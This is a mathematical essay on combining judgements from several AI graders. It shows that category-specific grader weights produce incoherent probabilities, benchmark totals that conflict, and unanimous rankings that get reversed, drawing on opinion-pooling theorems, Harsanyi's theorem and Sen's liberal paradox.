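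Coherence also requires each grader to have the same weight on every claim in a minimally inconsistent set of three or more, meaning a set whose members cannot all be true although any smaller selection of them can. At most k − 1 of the k claims in such a set can be true, so their probabilities cannot sum to more than k − 1. Suppose each grader gives probability 0 to the claim on which it has its smallest weight and probability 1 to the others. The pooled probabilities then sum to k minus the total of the graders' smallest weights, so that total must be at least 1. Since the graders' weights on any one claim sum to 1, this is possible only if each grader has the same weight on all k claims.

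Category-dependent weights can arise in practice when graders compare answers in pairs. Suppose an evaluator wants to rank answers x, y and z, which come from three model families, and has one grader from each family. To prevent self-preference, the evaluator excludes each grader from comparisons that involve its own family. The grader from z's family then has all the weight on "x is better than y", the grader from x's family on "y is better than z", and the grader from y's family on "z is better than x". If each grader gives its claim a probability of 0.8, the pooled probabilities sum to 2.4. Coherent probabilities for these claims can sum to at most 2, because no ranking makes all three true. Each grader can be perfectly coherent, so the incoherence comes from the exclusion rule, which is a form of category-dependent weighting.

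Two groups of claims can have different weights only if no minimally inconsistent set links them, directly or through a chain of other claims. Any consistent set of answers to one group is then compatible with any consistent set of answers to the other, so pooled probabilities that are coherent within each group are also coherent across both.

### Theorems that do not assume averaging

The proof so far assumes that the pool is a weighted average. The classical theorems show that no formula satisfying event-wise independence can favour different graders on different claims without a contradiction, provided that the agenda is a full algebra of events. A full algebra contains the negation of each of its claims and every combination of them with "and" or "or".

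Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, trace the main result to Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981. It applies to a full algebra of claims with at least three outcomes. Linear pools with one set of weights for all claims are the only rules that satisfy coherence, universal domain, event-wise independence and consensus preservation, which requires the pool to give a claim a probability of 1 whenever every grader does.

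The reasoning begins much as before. Event-wise independence gives each claim A its own pooling function D_A. For two claims A and B that exclude each other and leave another possibility open, additivity requires

D_A(x) + D_B(y) = D_(A or B)(x + y),

where x and y are the lists of the graders' probabilities for A and B. If every grader gives B a probability of 0, consensus preservation makes D_B equal to 0 as well. The equation then shows that D_A and D_(A or B) are the same function. Swapping A and B shows that D_B is also the same function, and the argument through single outcomes extends this to every claim. A single function D therefore applies throughout, and it satisfies D(x) + D(y) = D(x + y).

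This condition is Cauchy's functional equation. It implies that multiplying one grader's probability by a positive rational number multiplies that grader's contribution to the result by the same number. Because D is never negative, a contribution can never fall as the probability rises, so the rule also holds for irrational numbers. Each contribution is therefore a constant multiplied by the grader's probability, and these constants are the weights. They sum to 1 because the pooled probability must be 1 when every grader's probability is 1.

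McConway's paper and Wagner's *Allocation, Lehrer models, and the consensus of probabilities* (1982) also show that, on a full algebra of this size, any rule that uses the same function for every claim must be linear. Dietrich and List call this use of a single function neutrality, another name for systematicity.

Giving up unanimity would not help. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, studied quantities that vary continuously and showed that event-wise independence alone leads to the formula

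P(A) = w_0 q(A) + sum over i of w_i p_i(A).

Here q is a fixed probability distribution that the graders cannot influence, such as how often each fault occurred in earlier outputs. The weights, including w_0, are non-negative and sum to 1. This rule can give a claim a different probability from the one all the graders agree on, but each grader still has the same weight on every claim.

The theorems also assume that a probability can be any number between 0 and 1, but some AI graders use only a few values. *Realistic opinion aggregation* shows that if opinions can take only finitely many values, only dictatorships satisfy similar conditions. An average often falls between the permitted values. On a scale with steps of 0.1, for example, the average of 0.1 and 0.2 is not available. An evaluator can avoid this result by reporting the exact average instead of rounding it to the graders' scale.

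### Which agendas escape

Few panels judge a full algebra. If seven dimensions of harm are separate yes/no questions and any combination of answers is possible, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so the full algebra contains 2¹²⁸ claims, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Dietrich and List therefore asked which smaller agendas lead to the same conclusion. They allow any agenda that contains the negation of each of its claims.

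The broadest theorems apply to all agendas except nested ones. An agenda is nested if it consists of a series of claims, each of which implies the next, together with their negations. A severity scale is nested because "the harm is severe" implies "the harm is at least moderate", which implies "the harm is at least minor". A single yes/no question is also nested. Two unconnected yes/no questions are not, because an answer to one never implies an answer to the other.

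Nested agendas allow nonlinear rules. One of Dietrich and List's examples squares a weighted average. If two graders give 0.6 and 0.2 to "at least moderate", the equal-weight average is 0.4, so the pooled probability is 0.16 and the negation gets 0.84. However, the same function must apply to every claim in the chain, so nested agendas still don't permit a different specialist for each level of severity. The argument about "any violation" leads to the same conclusion, since each claim in the chain implies the next.

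For other agendas, the result depends on how much unanimous certainty the pool must preserve. Consensus preservation covers only certainty that the graders state. Consensus compatibility is stronger: if every grader's stated probabilities are consistent with certainty about some combination of claims, even one the graders were not asked about, the pool's probabilities must be too. An intermediate version covers conditional certainty, such as "if there is a privacy breach, there is also harmful advice". The table shows what each version implies when the rule also satisfies event-wise independence.

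| What the pool must preserve | Agendas that force one function for all claims | Agendas that force a linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the graders state | Path-connected | Path-connected and partitional |
| Conditional certainty that they might share | Non-nested | Non-simple, with more than four contingent claims |
| Any certainty that they might share | Non-nested | Non-nested, with more than four contingent claims |

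A contingent claim is neither certain nor impossible. An agenda is non-simple if it contains a minimally inconsistent set of at least three claims. It is partitional if it contains at least three claims of which exactly one must be true.

Path-connectedness requires a chain of conditional entailments from every contingent claim to every other. One claim conditionally entails a second if the first, together with further claims from the agenda, implies the second. To exclude trivial cases, those further claims must be consistent with the first claim and also with the negation of the second. In the running example, V implies "not M", and "not M" together with "not V" implies N. Similar steps connect all six contingent claims. V, M and N also form a partition, so the agenda meets the conditions in every row. Even the weakest version of unanimity therefore requires one set of weights for this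 agenda.

The agenda conditions are nearly exact. For finite agendas outside each class, Dietrich and List constructed a rule that meets the requirements but is not neutral or not linear, depending on the class. The exception is the partition condition, which is not always necessary. For example, comparisons among three or more answers are path-connected but never partitional, yet a rule that preserves conditional certainty on them must still be linear.

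Two unconnected yes/no questions show why the choice of unanimity condition matters. Suppose grader 1 gives 0.6 to both V and M, and grader 2 gives 0.2 to both. Each grader could privately be certain that the two faults always occur together. The specialist weights give pooled probabilities of 0.56 for V and 0.24 for M, and because these are unequal, they are inconsistent with that certainty. Separate weights therefore violate consensus compatibility, even though they satisfy consensus preservation. With three such questions there are six contingent claims, and consensus compatibility then requires a linear pool with common weights.

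Dietrich and List consider the stronger conditions defensible in some cases but less compelling than plain consensus preservation. For AI graders, the stronger conditions seem hard to justify, because an evaluator who suspects that the graders share such a belief can ask them about it. Adding "V and M always occur together" to the agenda connects the two questions, so both must use the same weights. If the evaluator does not add it, there is little reason to preserve a belief that no grader has expressed.

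*Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) uses propositional logic to restate the result for non-nested agendas, as a first step towards a theorem on how groups learn. The claims on an agenda are formulas built from a finite number of basic statements with "not", "and", "or" and "if". The proof translates each formula into the set of situations in which it is true and then applies Dietrich and List's theorem. Event-wise independence and consensus compatibility therefore imply linear pooling on every non-nested agenda with more than four contingent formulas. The restatement makes the theorem easier to apply to claims in ordinary language but does not extend it to new kinds of agenda.

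Their political example also shows what would go wrong with category-dependent weights. Three people assess the statements that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions (a) and that the country needs new immigration policies (b). They give b probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and "a and b" probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. If the group took its probability for b from the third person and its probability for "a and b" from the first, it would give b a probability of 0.4 and "a and b" a probability of 0.6, although "a and b" cannot be true unless b is.

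### The dispute over event-wise independence

An evaluator who wants different weights on connected claims must drop one of the premises. Without universal domain, the rule fails for some disagreements between graders. Dropping unanimity still leaves the weights fixed across a full algebra. Critics have therefore focused on event-wise independence.

Their main objection is that it discards relevant information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) gives an example in which Mr X wants to know whether Richard Nixon legally resides in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors he doesn't know. Because he suspects that many professors are eccentric, he also asks them whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The first professor gives New Jersey a probability of 0.85 and is certain that Nixon is human. The second gives New Jersey 0.9 and is certain that Nixon is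 an extraterrestrial.

If Mr X saw only the answers about residence, equal weights would be reasonable and would give 0.875. Once he has seen the other answers, he should ignore the second professor and adopt 0.85. Event-wise independence rules out this change, because it does not let the answers about extraterrestrials affect the pooled probability for New Jersey. The difference is small here because the professors nearly agree about residence, as Kyburg and Pittarelli acknowledge. If the second professor had given New Jersey 0.2, ignoring that answer would have changed the result from 0.525 to 0.85. Kyburg and Pittarelli also concede that someone who believes in extraterrestrials might be good at keeping track of the celebrities they suspect.

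AI graders present the same problem. Suppose an evaluator asks each grader whether an output written in English is in French, and one grader says yes. That mistake is a reason to trust the grader's privacy score less. But if the evaluator gives the score less weight for that reason, the pooled probability of a privacy breach depends on what the grader said about language, which violates event-wise independence. The evaluator can avoid the violation by asking such control questions about earlier outputs and fixing the weights before the graders see the new one, but this misses mistakes that occur only on the new output.

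A second objection is that pooling can make two claims dependent even when every grader considers them independent. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, describe two agents who agree that two events are independent, meaning that learning about one tells them nothing about the other. One agent gives both events a probability of 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. With equal weights, the pooled probabilities are 0.65 and 0.55. If the events were still independent, the probability of both would be 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575, but the pooled probability of both is 0.365.

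If the events are a privacy breach and harmful medical advice, the linear pool implies that one fault makes the other slightly more likely, even though the two are independent under each agent's probabilities. This happens because the second agent gives both events higher probabilities than the first does. Kyburg and Pittarelli regard the effect as harmless if the events' independence is a numerical accident, but not if it reflects knowledge of how the events arise.

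Defenders of event-wise independence argue that a group's view on an issue should depend on its members' views on that issue. McConway showed that, on a full algebra, this requirement is also equivalent to the marginalisation property, under which merging categories before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. With equal weights, for example, "any violation" gets 0.7 in either order.

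Rules without the marginalisation property can give different results depending on how finely the evaluator divides the categories. If the developer rescales the category-weighted figures for V, M and N to sum to 1, "no fault" gets 0.23, but it would get 0.3 if the graders reported only "any violation" and "no fault". Someone could therefore change the pooled risk of an answer by splitting a category. Kyburg and Pittarelli criticise the property because the result ignores any detail that the merged categories leave out, which is the same reason others value it.

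Dietrich and List's objection about compound claims does not apply to separate, specific claims, such as "breaches privacy" and "contains harmful medical advice", but unconnected claims like these can have different weights anyway. The requirement prevents category-dependent weights on agendas with summary categories or mutually exclusive options. It is less convincing in those cases, because summary categories are compound claims and evidence for one exclusive option counts against the others.

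Even so, the Nixon example does not support category-dependent weights, because Mr X's reason for distrusting the second professor applies to all of that professor's answers. An evaluator can respond to such evidence by choosing new weights for each output and applying the same weights to every claim about it. The pooled judgement of each output is then an ordinary weighted average, so it is coherent even when the weights depend on everything the graders said. Such weights can reduce an unreliable grader's influence on one output, but they cannot give a grader more influence on medicine than on privacy within that output.

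## Averages over overlapping sets of test items

A benchmark report usually gives a model's average score in categories such as coding and medical questions. These categories are sets of test items, not claims about one output. An evaluator can favour different graders in different categories without contradiction by setting the graders' weights separately for each item. If the evaluator instead sets them for each category in the report, the totals conflict once two categories share an item.

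Many collections allow such overlaps. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, which combines 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks and allows each item to have several subject labels. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for reporting AI evaluations, gives each benchmark one or more of 18 category tags.

### Weights on items and weights on categories

Suppose a benchmark has three items. One is tagged "coding", one is tagged "medical", and the third, perhaps a request for a program that calculates drug doses, has both tags. Two graders score a model's answers from 0 to 10. Grader 1 has a weight of 0.9 on coding and 0.1 on medicine, and grader 2 has the reverse.

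| | Coding only | Both tags | Medical only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Grader 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Pooled with the coding weights | 7.6 | 7.4 | |
| Pooled with the medical weights | | 2.6 | 6 |

The item with both tags has two pooled scores. It contributes 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 to the coding total and 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 to the medical total. The coding total is therefore 15 and the medical total 8.6.

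Adding the medical-only item to the coding total gives 21 for all three items, but adding the coding-only item to the medical total gives 16.2. The overlap also has two totals, 7.4 and 2.6. Separate weights for the overlap and the union would not help. Equal weights, for example, give 5 for the overlap and 17 for the union, and neither figure matches the totals above.

For any two categories C and D, coherent totals satisfy

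T(C or D) + T(C and D) = T(C) + T(D),

because both sides count each shared item twice and every other item once. Let s_i(t) be grader i's score for the model's answer to item t. With item-level weights, the pooled score of the item is

s(t) = sum over i of w_i(t) s_i(t),

and T(C) is the sum of s(t) over the items in C. The equation then holds for all categories, including any that the evaluator adds later.

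With category-level weights, T(C) is instead the sum over graders of w_i(C) multiplied by grader i's total for C. Suppose C and D share an item and each also has an item of its own. If grader i raises its score by 1 on an item that only C contains, T(C) rises by w_i(C) and the union's total rises by w_i(C or D), so these weights must be equal. By the same argument, w_i(D) must equal w_i(C or D). Raising the score of a shared item then shows that the overlap must also have this weight. Category-level weights are therefore coherent for every set of scores only if overlapping categories use the same weights.

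### Why item scores escape the constraint on probabilities

Item-level weighting pools the graders' scores on each item first and then adds up the results. This works because item scores have no required total, so a model can score 10 on every item or 0 on every item. The same method fails for claims about one output, where the probabilities of the possible outcomes must sum to 1. In the running example, the specialist weights give V, M and N pooled probabilities of 0.56, 0.46 and 0.3. We could define the probability of "any violation" as the sum of the first two, but the three outcomes would still sum to 1.32.

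Graders can still happen to agree on a total. Suppose grader 1 gives a model 4 on a coding item and 9 on a medical item, and grader 2 gives it 9 and 4. Both totals are 13, but with the specialist weights each item has a pooled score of 4.5, so the pooled total is 9. The pooled scores are coherent because they sum to the pooled total, but they don't preserve the total on which the graders agree. A pool of probabilities has to preserve such a total, since every coherent grader's probabilities for the three outcomes sum to 1.

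Item-level weighting also violates event-wise independence for categories, because the pooled total for a category depends on how each grader distributed its points among the items, not just on the graders' totals. An evaluator who wants to let readers form their own categories must therefore publish the scores for each item.

### Items with several tags

An evaluator with separate weights for coding and medicine needs a rule for items tagged with both. The simplest rule uses the weights of the item's primary tag. A second rule averages the weights of all its tags. A third treats "coding and medical" as a separate category and estimates its weights from the items in it. All three rules are coherent, because each gives every item a single pooled score, but they can give a model very different results.

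| Rule | Grader 1's weight on the shared item | Pooled score of the shared item | Model's average over the three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary tag is "coding" | 0.9 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Primary tag is "medical" | 0.1 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Average of the two tags' weights | 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Same rule after "coding" splits into two tags | 0.63 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Own weights for the combination, if the labels suggest 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 5.8 |

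Suppose a rival model gets 6.3 from both graders on every item, so its average is 6.3 under every rule. The first model ranks above it if the primary tag is "coding" and below it if the primary tag is "medical".

The primary-tag rule gives every item to a specialist, but its results depend heavily on correct labels. *Evaluation Cards* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to tag 635 benchmarks from their names alone. The model tagged JudgeBench, which tests AI graders, as "law", and the compilers later changed the tag to "applied reasoning" and "general". If a legal specialist had most of the weight for law, that correction would change the pooled scores for all of JudgeBench. BenchHub's classifier assigns the right subject to 87.1% of items in its validation data. At a similar error rate, about one item in eight would get weights meant for another subject.

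Averaging the tags' weights makes a single wrong label less harmful, but the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the categories. Suppose the evaluator splits "coding" into "programming" and "software design", gives the shared item both new tags, and keeps the old coding weights for each. Grader 1's weight on that item rises from 0.5 to (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.63. The model's average rises from 6.2 to 6.5 and it overtakes its rival, although neither the answers nor the graders' scores have changed. Splitting "medical" instead would lower the shared item's score from 5 to 4.2. The evaluator can prevent this by averaging the new tags within the old category first, and then across the main categories.

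Separate weights for each combination of tags avoid the problem, because renaming or splitting a tag has no effect as long as the same items stay together. They can also reflect a skill that neither tag predicts, such as checking medical calculations in code. But 18 tags have 262,143 possible combinations. Even if no item has more than two tags, there are 171 combinations, which would require 8,550 human labels at 50 per combination.

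Where labels are scarce, the evaluator can use the shrinkage formula for category weights to shrink the combination's own weights towards the average of its tags' weights. With 50 labels and m = 64, a weight of 0.3 for grader 1 would become about 0.41. This seems the best general rule, provided that the evaluator first averages subcategories within their parent categories.

The evaluator should also fix the item weights before choosing the report's categories. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorted 1,024 tasks from real users into 12 categories, then merged these into five to compare models. With fixed item weights, merging categories changes only which scores go into each average. New grader weights for the five merged categories would also change the item scores.

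How much each category counts in the overall score is a separate choice. If every category counts equally, an item with two tags counts in both. With averaged weights, the example has a coding average of 6.3 and a medical average of 5.5, which average to 5.9, compared with 6.2 when each item counts once. Counting categories equally also means that splitting one of two categories in two raises its share of the overall score from a half to two-thirds.

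Weighting categories equally instead of tasks does not always change the ranking much. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of genomic models, has 100 tasks in 13 categories. One category contains 30 tasks, so its weight falls from 30% to 7.7% when categories count equally. The rankings of 40 models under the two weightings still had a correlation of 0.988.

Larger changes in the mix of test items matter more. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied data from LMArena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, in *Who Defines "Best"?*. They found that rankings within single categories correlated with the overall ranking at values from 0.60 to above 0.93. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. Jung and colleagues also built an interface that lets users choose how much each category counts. Such weights apply to all graders alike and don't make the totals incoherent.

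### When the pool reverses a unanimous ranking

Item-level weights can still produce a ranking that contradicts every grader's own. Suppose coding and medicine each make up half of a benchmark and share no items. Grader 1 gives model A an average of 4 on coding and 9 on medicine, and grader 2 gives it 9 on coding and 4 on medicine. Both graders give model B an average of 6 in each category.

| | Coding | Medical | Overall |
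|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, according to grader 1 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Model A, according to grader 2 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Model B, according to either grader | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Model A, pooled with specialist weights of 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both graders rank A first overall. If each has weight w in its own speciality and 1 − w in the other category, A's pooled score in each category is

4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w.

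B's pooled score is always 6, so B wins once w exceeds 0.6, which is not an extreme weight. The earlier example with 50 labels per category gave a shrunk weight of 0.63, at which A scores 5.85 and loses.

The reversal occurs because each grader gives A a low score in its own speciality and a high one elsewhere. Weighting by speciality puts most of the weight on the two low scores. The graders agree on A for opposite reasons, so it is debatable whether the pooled result should follow their agreement.

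The graders' agreement also depends on the mix of items. If coding makes up a share q of the benchmark, grader 1's overall score for A is 9 − 5q and grader 2's is 4 + 5q. Both exceed 6 only if q lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With 70% coding items, grader 1 gives A 5.5 and prefers B, so they no longer agree.

If every grader scores model A above model B on every item, item-level weights cannot reverse the ranking as long as both models' answers to an item get the same weights. Li and colleagues' Jury-on-Demand doesn't guarantee matching weights, because it predicts each grader's reliability partly from the text of the answer. Suppose grader 1 gives A's answer 4 and B's 3, while grader 2 gives them 9 and 8. If grader 1 has a weight of 0.9 on A's answer and grader 2 has a weight of 0.9 on B's, the pooled scores are 4.5 for A and 7.5 for B, even though both graders scored A higher.

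Training a model to raise its pooled score can lower the average score that every grader gives it. Suppose again that each grader has a weight of 0.9 in its specialty and 0.1 in the other category, with grader 1 specializing in coding and grader 2 in medicine. If a change to the model's coding style raises grader 1's coding score by 1 and lowers grader 2's by 8, the pooled coding score rises by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1. If a change to its medical answers raises grader 2's medical score by 1 and lowers grader 1's by 8, the pooled medical score also rises by 0.1. After both changes, each grader's average across the two categories has fallen by 3.5 points.

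*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives the general reason in its analysis of compromise between agents with different goals. Suppose each agent's choices contribute separately to everyone's utility, and the contributions add up. Then the outcome can be Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing, only if all the agents maximise the same weighted sum. In a benchmark, the categories correspond to the agents' choices. If the grader weights differ between categories, trades between categories can leave every grader less satisfied.

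It is unclear how often reversals occur in practice. Many models are close overall but have different strengths. Among pairs of models within five percentage points of each other on BenchHub's English items, the median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points, but the median of their average per-subject difference was 4.70 points. Small changes in weights could reorder such pairs. But a reversal also requires graders to disagree about where a model is strong, which these figures don't measure.

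Lin and colleagues tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-Large as graders and found that the three gave very similar results, so the choice of grader had little effect on the final ranking. With graders this similar, both reversals and gains from category weights would be rare. Lin and colleagues recommended a single grader but suggested that future versions might use a different one for each kind of task. That would set w to 1, and A's pooled score in the example would fall to 4.

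### Why only common weights prevent reversals

Any difference in a grader's weights between categories leads to a reversal for some set of scores. To prove this, let q_c be the share of items in category c, and let d_i(c) be model A's average score minus model B's, according to grider i. The categories share no items, and every share is positive. Grader i ranks A at least as high as B if

sum over c of q_c d_i(c) ≥ 0,

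and the pool does so if

sum over i and c of q_c w_i(c) d_i(c) ≥ 0.

Overall unanimity requires the second inequality to hold whenever the first holds for every grader.

Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, turns this requirement into an equation. Take lists of numbers g_1, ..., g_n and h, all of the same length, and write g · d for the sum of the products of matching entries in g and d. Exactly one of two statements is true:

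1. h = λ_1 g_1 + ... + λ_n g_n for some numbers λ_i that are all at least 0.
2. Some list d satisfies g_i · d ≥ 0 for every i, but h · d < 0.

In our case, each list has one entry for every combination of a grader and a category. The list g_i contains q_c in the entries for grader i and 0 elsewhere, so g_i · d is grader i's overall difference between the models. The list h contains q_c w_i(c), so h · d is the pooled difference. The second statement then describes a violation of unanimity. If unanimity holds for every possible set of scores, the first statement must be true. Comparing the entries for grader i and category c gives

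q_c w_i(c) = λ_i q_c, and therefore w_i(c) = λ_i.

The right-hand side does not depend on c, so grader i has the same weight in every category. Conversely, if each grader has the same weight in every category, the pooled difference is a weighted average of the graders' overall differences, so it cannot be negative if none of them is.

The result still holds when the scoring scale is limited, because we can shrink all the differences in d by the same factor without changing any ranking. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses the same two steps to study the merger of two groups. If the merged group's utility is not a positive combination of the two groups' utilities, then by Farkas' lemma there is a change that neither group opposes but the merged group rejects. The proof then scales this change down until it fits within the available options.

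We can also construct a reversal by shifting one grader's scores between categories, even if the other graders agree about everything. Suppose models A and B start with identical scores, and grader i has a larger weight in category c than in category k. For a small positive number e, we lower grader i's score for A by e/q_c in category c and raise it by e/q_k in category k. Grader i's overall score for A does not change, but A's pooled score falls by e × (w_i(c) − w_i(k)). If we then raise all of A's scores by less than this amount, every grader strictly prefers A, but B still has the higher pooled score.

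If the weights differ only slightly, the violations are small. A violation occurs when the pool scores one model above another that every grader ranks at least as high, and its size is the first model's lead. A theorem in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) implies that the largest possible violation is exactly twice the distance between the pooled score and the nearest score that uses common non-negative weights. This distance is the largest difference between the two scores over all possible inputs.

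With two equal categories, two graders and a scale from 0 to 10, the largest violation is 10(2w − 1) points when w is at least 0.5. This is 8 points at w = 0.9, 2.6 at 0.63 and 1 at 0.55. In the worst case, each grader gives one model 10 in its own speciality and 0 in the other, and gives the second model the reverse. Both graders then give both models 5 overall, but at w = 0.9 the pooled scores are 9 and 1. An evaluator can therefore set the weights to keep the violation within a chosen limit.

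### Harsanyi's theorem and linear pooling

This result is closely related to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that individuals and a social planner all rank lotteries by expected utility. If the planner is indifferent whenever every individual is indifferent, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contains a mistake and that later authors supplied several correct ones.

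In a benchmark, the models are the options, a grader's overall score is an individual's utility, and the pooled overall score is the planner's utility. A lottery is a service that sends each query at random to one of two models, so its expected scores are weighted averages of the two models' scores. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the pooled overall score is a weighted sum of the graders' overall scores. As in the proof above, this can hold for all possible scores only if each grader has the same weight in every category.

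*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) bases its proof on a simpler lemma about equalities instead of inequalities. If a linear function is zero whenever several others are all zero, it is a weighted sum of them. Indifference alone therefore leads to common weights, but some could be negative. Farkas' lemma rules out negative weights because it also uses cases where every grader ranks one model at least as high as the other.

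The same reasoning leads to linear pooling of probabilities. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) derive versions of both results from one theorem and credit Mongin and De Meyer with showing the connection in 1995. For probabilities, unanimity means that if every grader considers one claim at least as likely as another, its pooled probability must be at least as high. A short list of claims provides too few comparisons to determine the weights, so one version of the argument adds coin tosses with every possible bias. Graders can then judge, for example, whether a privacy breach is at least as likely as heads on a coin that has a 40% chance of landing heads.

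Unlike McConway's theorem, this argument does not assume event-wise independence. It applies to one set of judgements at a time, so it holds even if the weights change from one output to the next. An evaluator who gives up event-wise independence to keep category-dependent weights can therefore still violate unanimity about which events are more likely. In the running example, both graders give "no fault" a probability of 0.3, the same as the probability of heads on a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Rescaling the category-weighted probabilities to sum to 1 lowers "no fault" to 0.23, so the pool ranks it as less likely than heads.

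## Giving each grader the final say on its own category

Full deference, the extreme form of category weighting, gives a specialist a weight of 1 on its own category and therefore an expert right, or final say, over it. If two graders have expert rights over connected claims, the panel will sometimes have to overrule either an expert or a unanimous verdict.

Suppose a panel checks whether a model has helped someone to cause harm. It judges three claims about each output:

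- a: the output gives operational detail.
- c: the request is malicious.
- b: there is a violation, which the developer defines as a and c together.

Grader 1 is the expert on a, and grader 2 is the expert on c.

| | a: operational detail | c: malicious request | b: violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Grader 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Panel | Yes (grader 1's right) | Yes (grader 2's right) | No (unanimity) |

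Each grader's judgements are consistent. Grader 1 rejects b because it considers the request innocent, and grader 2 rejects b because it considers the output too vague to be useful. But the expert rights require the panel to accept a and c, which together imply b, while the unanimity principle requires it to accept "not b".

Less extreme weights cause the same problem. If each grader has a weight of w on its own claim and 1 − w on the other's, and "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the pooled probabilities are w for a, w for c and 0 for b. Since b has probability 0, a and c cannot both be true, so their probabilities can sum to at most 1. They sum to 2w, which is more than 1 whenever w exceeds 0.5. The excess is 0.8 when w is 0.9, and 1 under full deference. For yes/no verdicts in a panel of two, any weight above 0.5 has the same effect as full deference.

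*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004; journal version 2008) describes a climate committee with the same problem. Half the members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. The emissions experts think that emissions are above the threshold but that this would not cause warming. The other half think that emissions are not above the threshold but that exceeding it would cause warming. Every member therefore rejects the claim that there will be global warming, although it follows from the claims that each half accepts in its own area of expertise.

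### The theorem and its proof

The general result applies to an agenda of contingent claims and their negations. Each grader's judgements are consistent and complete, so for each claim, the grader accepts either the claim or its negation, but not both.

A grader is decisive on a claim p if the panel accepts p exactly when that grader does, and likewise for "not p". This formalizes the idea of an expert right.

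Let p\* be either p or "not p", and let q\* be either q or "not q". Two claims p and q are conditionally dependent if, for some choice of p\* and q\*, there is a set Y of claims from the agenda, possibly empty, that is consistent with p\* and with q\* separately but not with both together. In the example, a and c are conditionally dependent because "not b" is consistent with either of them but not with both. The claims a and b are also conditionally dependent, since "not a" contradicts b even when Y is empty. The same holds for c and b.

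An agenda is connected if every two of its claims are conditionally dependent, as they are in the example. Suppose a rule makes at least two graders each decisive on at least one claim. By Dietrich and List's theorem, such a rule cannot satisfy both universal domain and the claim-by-claim form of the unanimity principle on a connected agenda and still always produce consistent panel judgements.

To prove it, suppose that grader i is decisive on p and grader j on q. Because the agenda is connected, we can choose p\*, q\* and Y as above. Let grader i accept p\* and everything in Y, which it can do consistently, and let grader j accept q\* and everything in Y. Let every other grader copy one of these two. Universal domain requires the rule to handle this case. The panel must then accept p\* because grader i is decisive on p, q\* because grader j is decisive on q, and all of Y because every grader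 accepts it. But p\*, q\* and Y cannot all be true, so the panel's judgements are inconsistent.

The converse also holds. If an agenda is not connected, it contains two claims p and q that are not conditionally dependent. The panel can adopt grader 1's verdict on p, grader 2's verdict on q, and every claim that all the graders accept. Each of the two verdicts is consistent with the unanimous claims, because the grader who gave it also accepts those claims. Since p and q are not conditionally dependent, everything the panel accepts is consistent.

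An evaluator who has already assigned the expert rights only needs to check whether the two claims they cover are conditionally dependent. If they are, the proof applies regardless of what else the panel judges.

### Subgroups and vetoes

Giving rights to teams of specialists does not avoid the problem. Suppose three graders specialise in operational detail and three others in malicious intent, and each team decides its own claim only when its members all agree. This right is weak because it doesn't constrain the panel when a team is divided. But all three detail specialists can accept a and reject c while all three intent specialists do the reverse, which produces the same contradiction. Dietrich and List prove the theorem for any two such teams with no member in common.

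Giving graders vetoes instead of the power to decide leads to the same impossibility if the panel must give a verdict on every claim. A veto only prevents the panel from accepting a claim. But if grader 1 has a veto over both a and "not a" and accepts a, the panel cannot accept "not a" and so must accept a. The two vetoes together therefore amount to a full expert right. A panel that may return "undecided" can respect both graders' vetoes and the unanimous rejection of b by leaving a or c open.

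*Expert Classification Aggregation* (2024) gives a related result about rules that combine how several people sort objects into categories, where every category must receive at least one object. If there are at least two categories and at least as many objects as categories, no such rule can satisfy both unanimity and a minimal form of expertise.

Suppose a panel must sort three answers into "pass" and "fail" and use both labels. Grader 1 has the final say on the first answer and grader 2 on the second. Each grader passes the answer it decides and fails the other's, and both pass the third. The first two answers then pass because the deciding grader passed them, and the third passes by unanimity, so no answer is labelled "fail". With more than two categories, some rules that give up unanimity respect minimal expertise.

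### Sen's liberal paradox

The theorem generalises a result that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen showed that a society can't always both let people decide private matters for themselves and respect every preference that all its members share. The second requirement is known as the Pareto principle. The two can conflict even if only two people have rights and each right covers a single pair of options.

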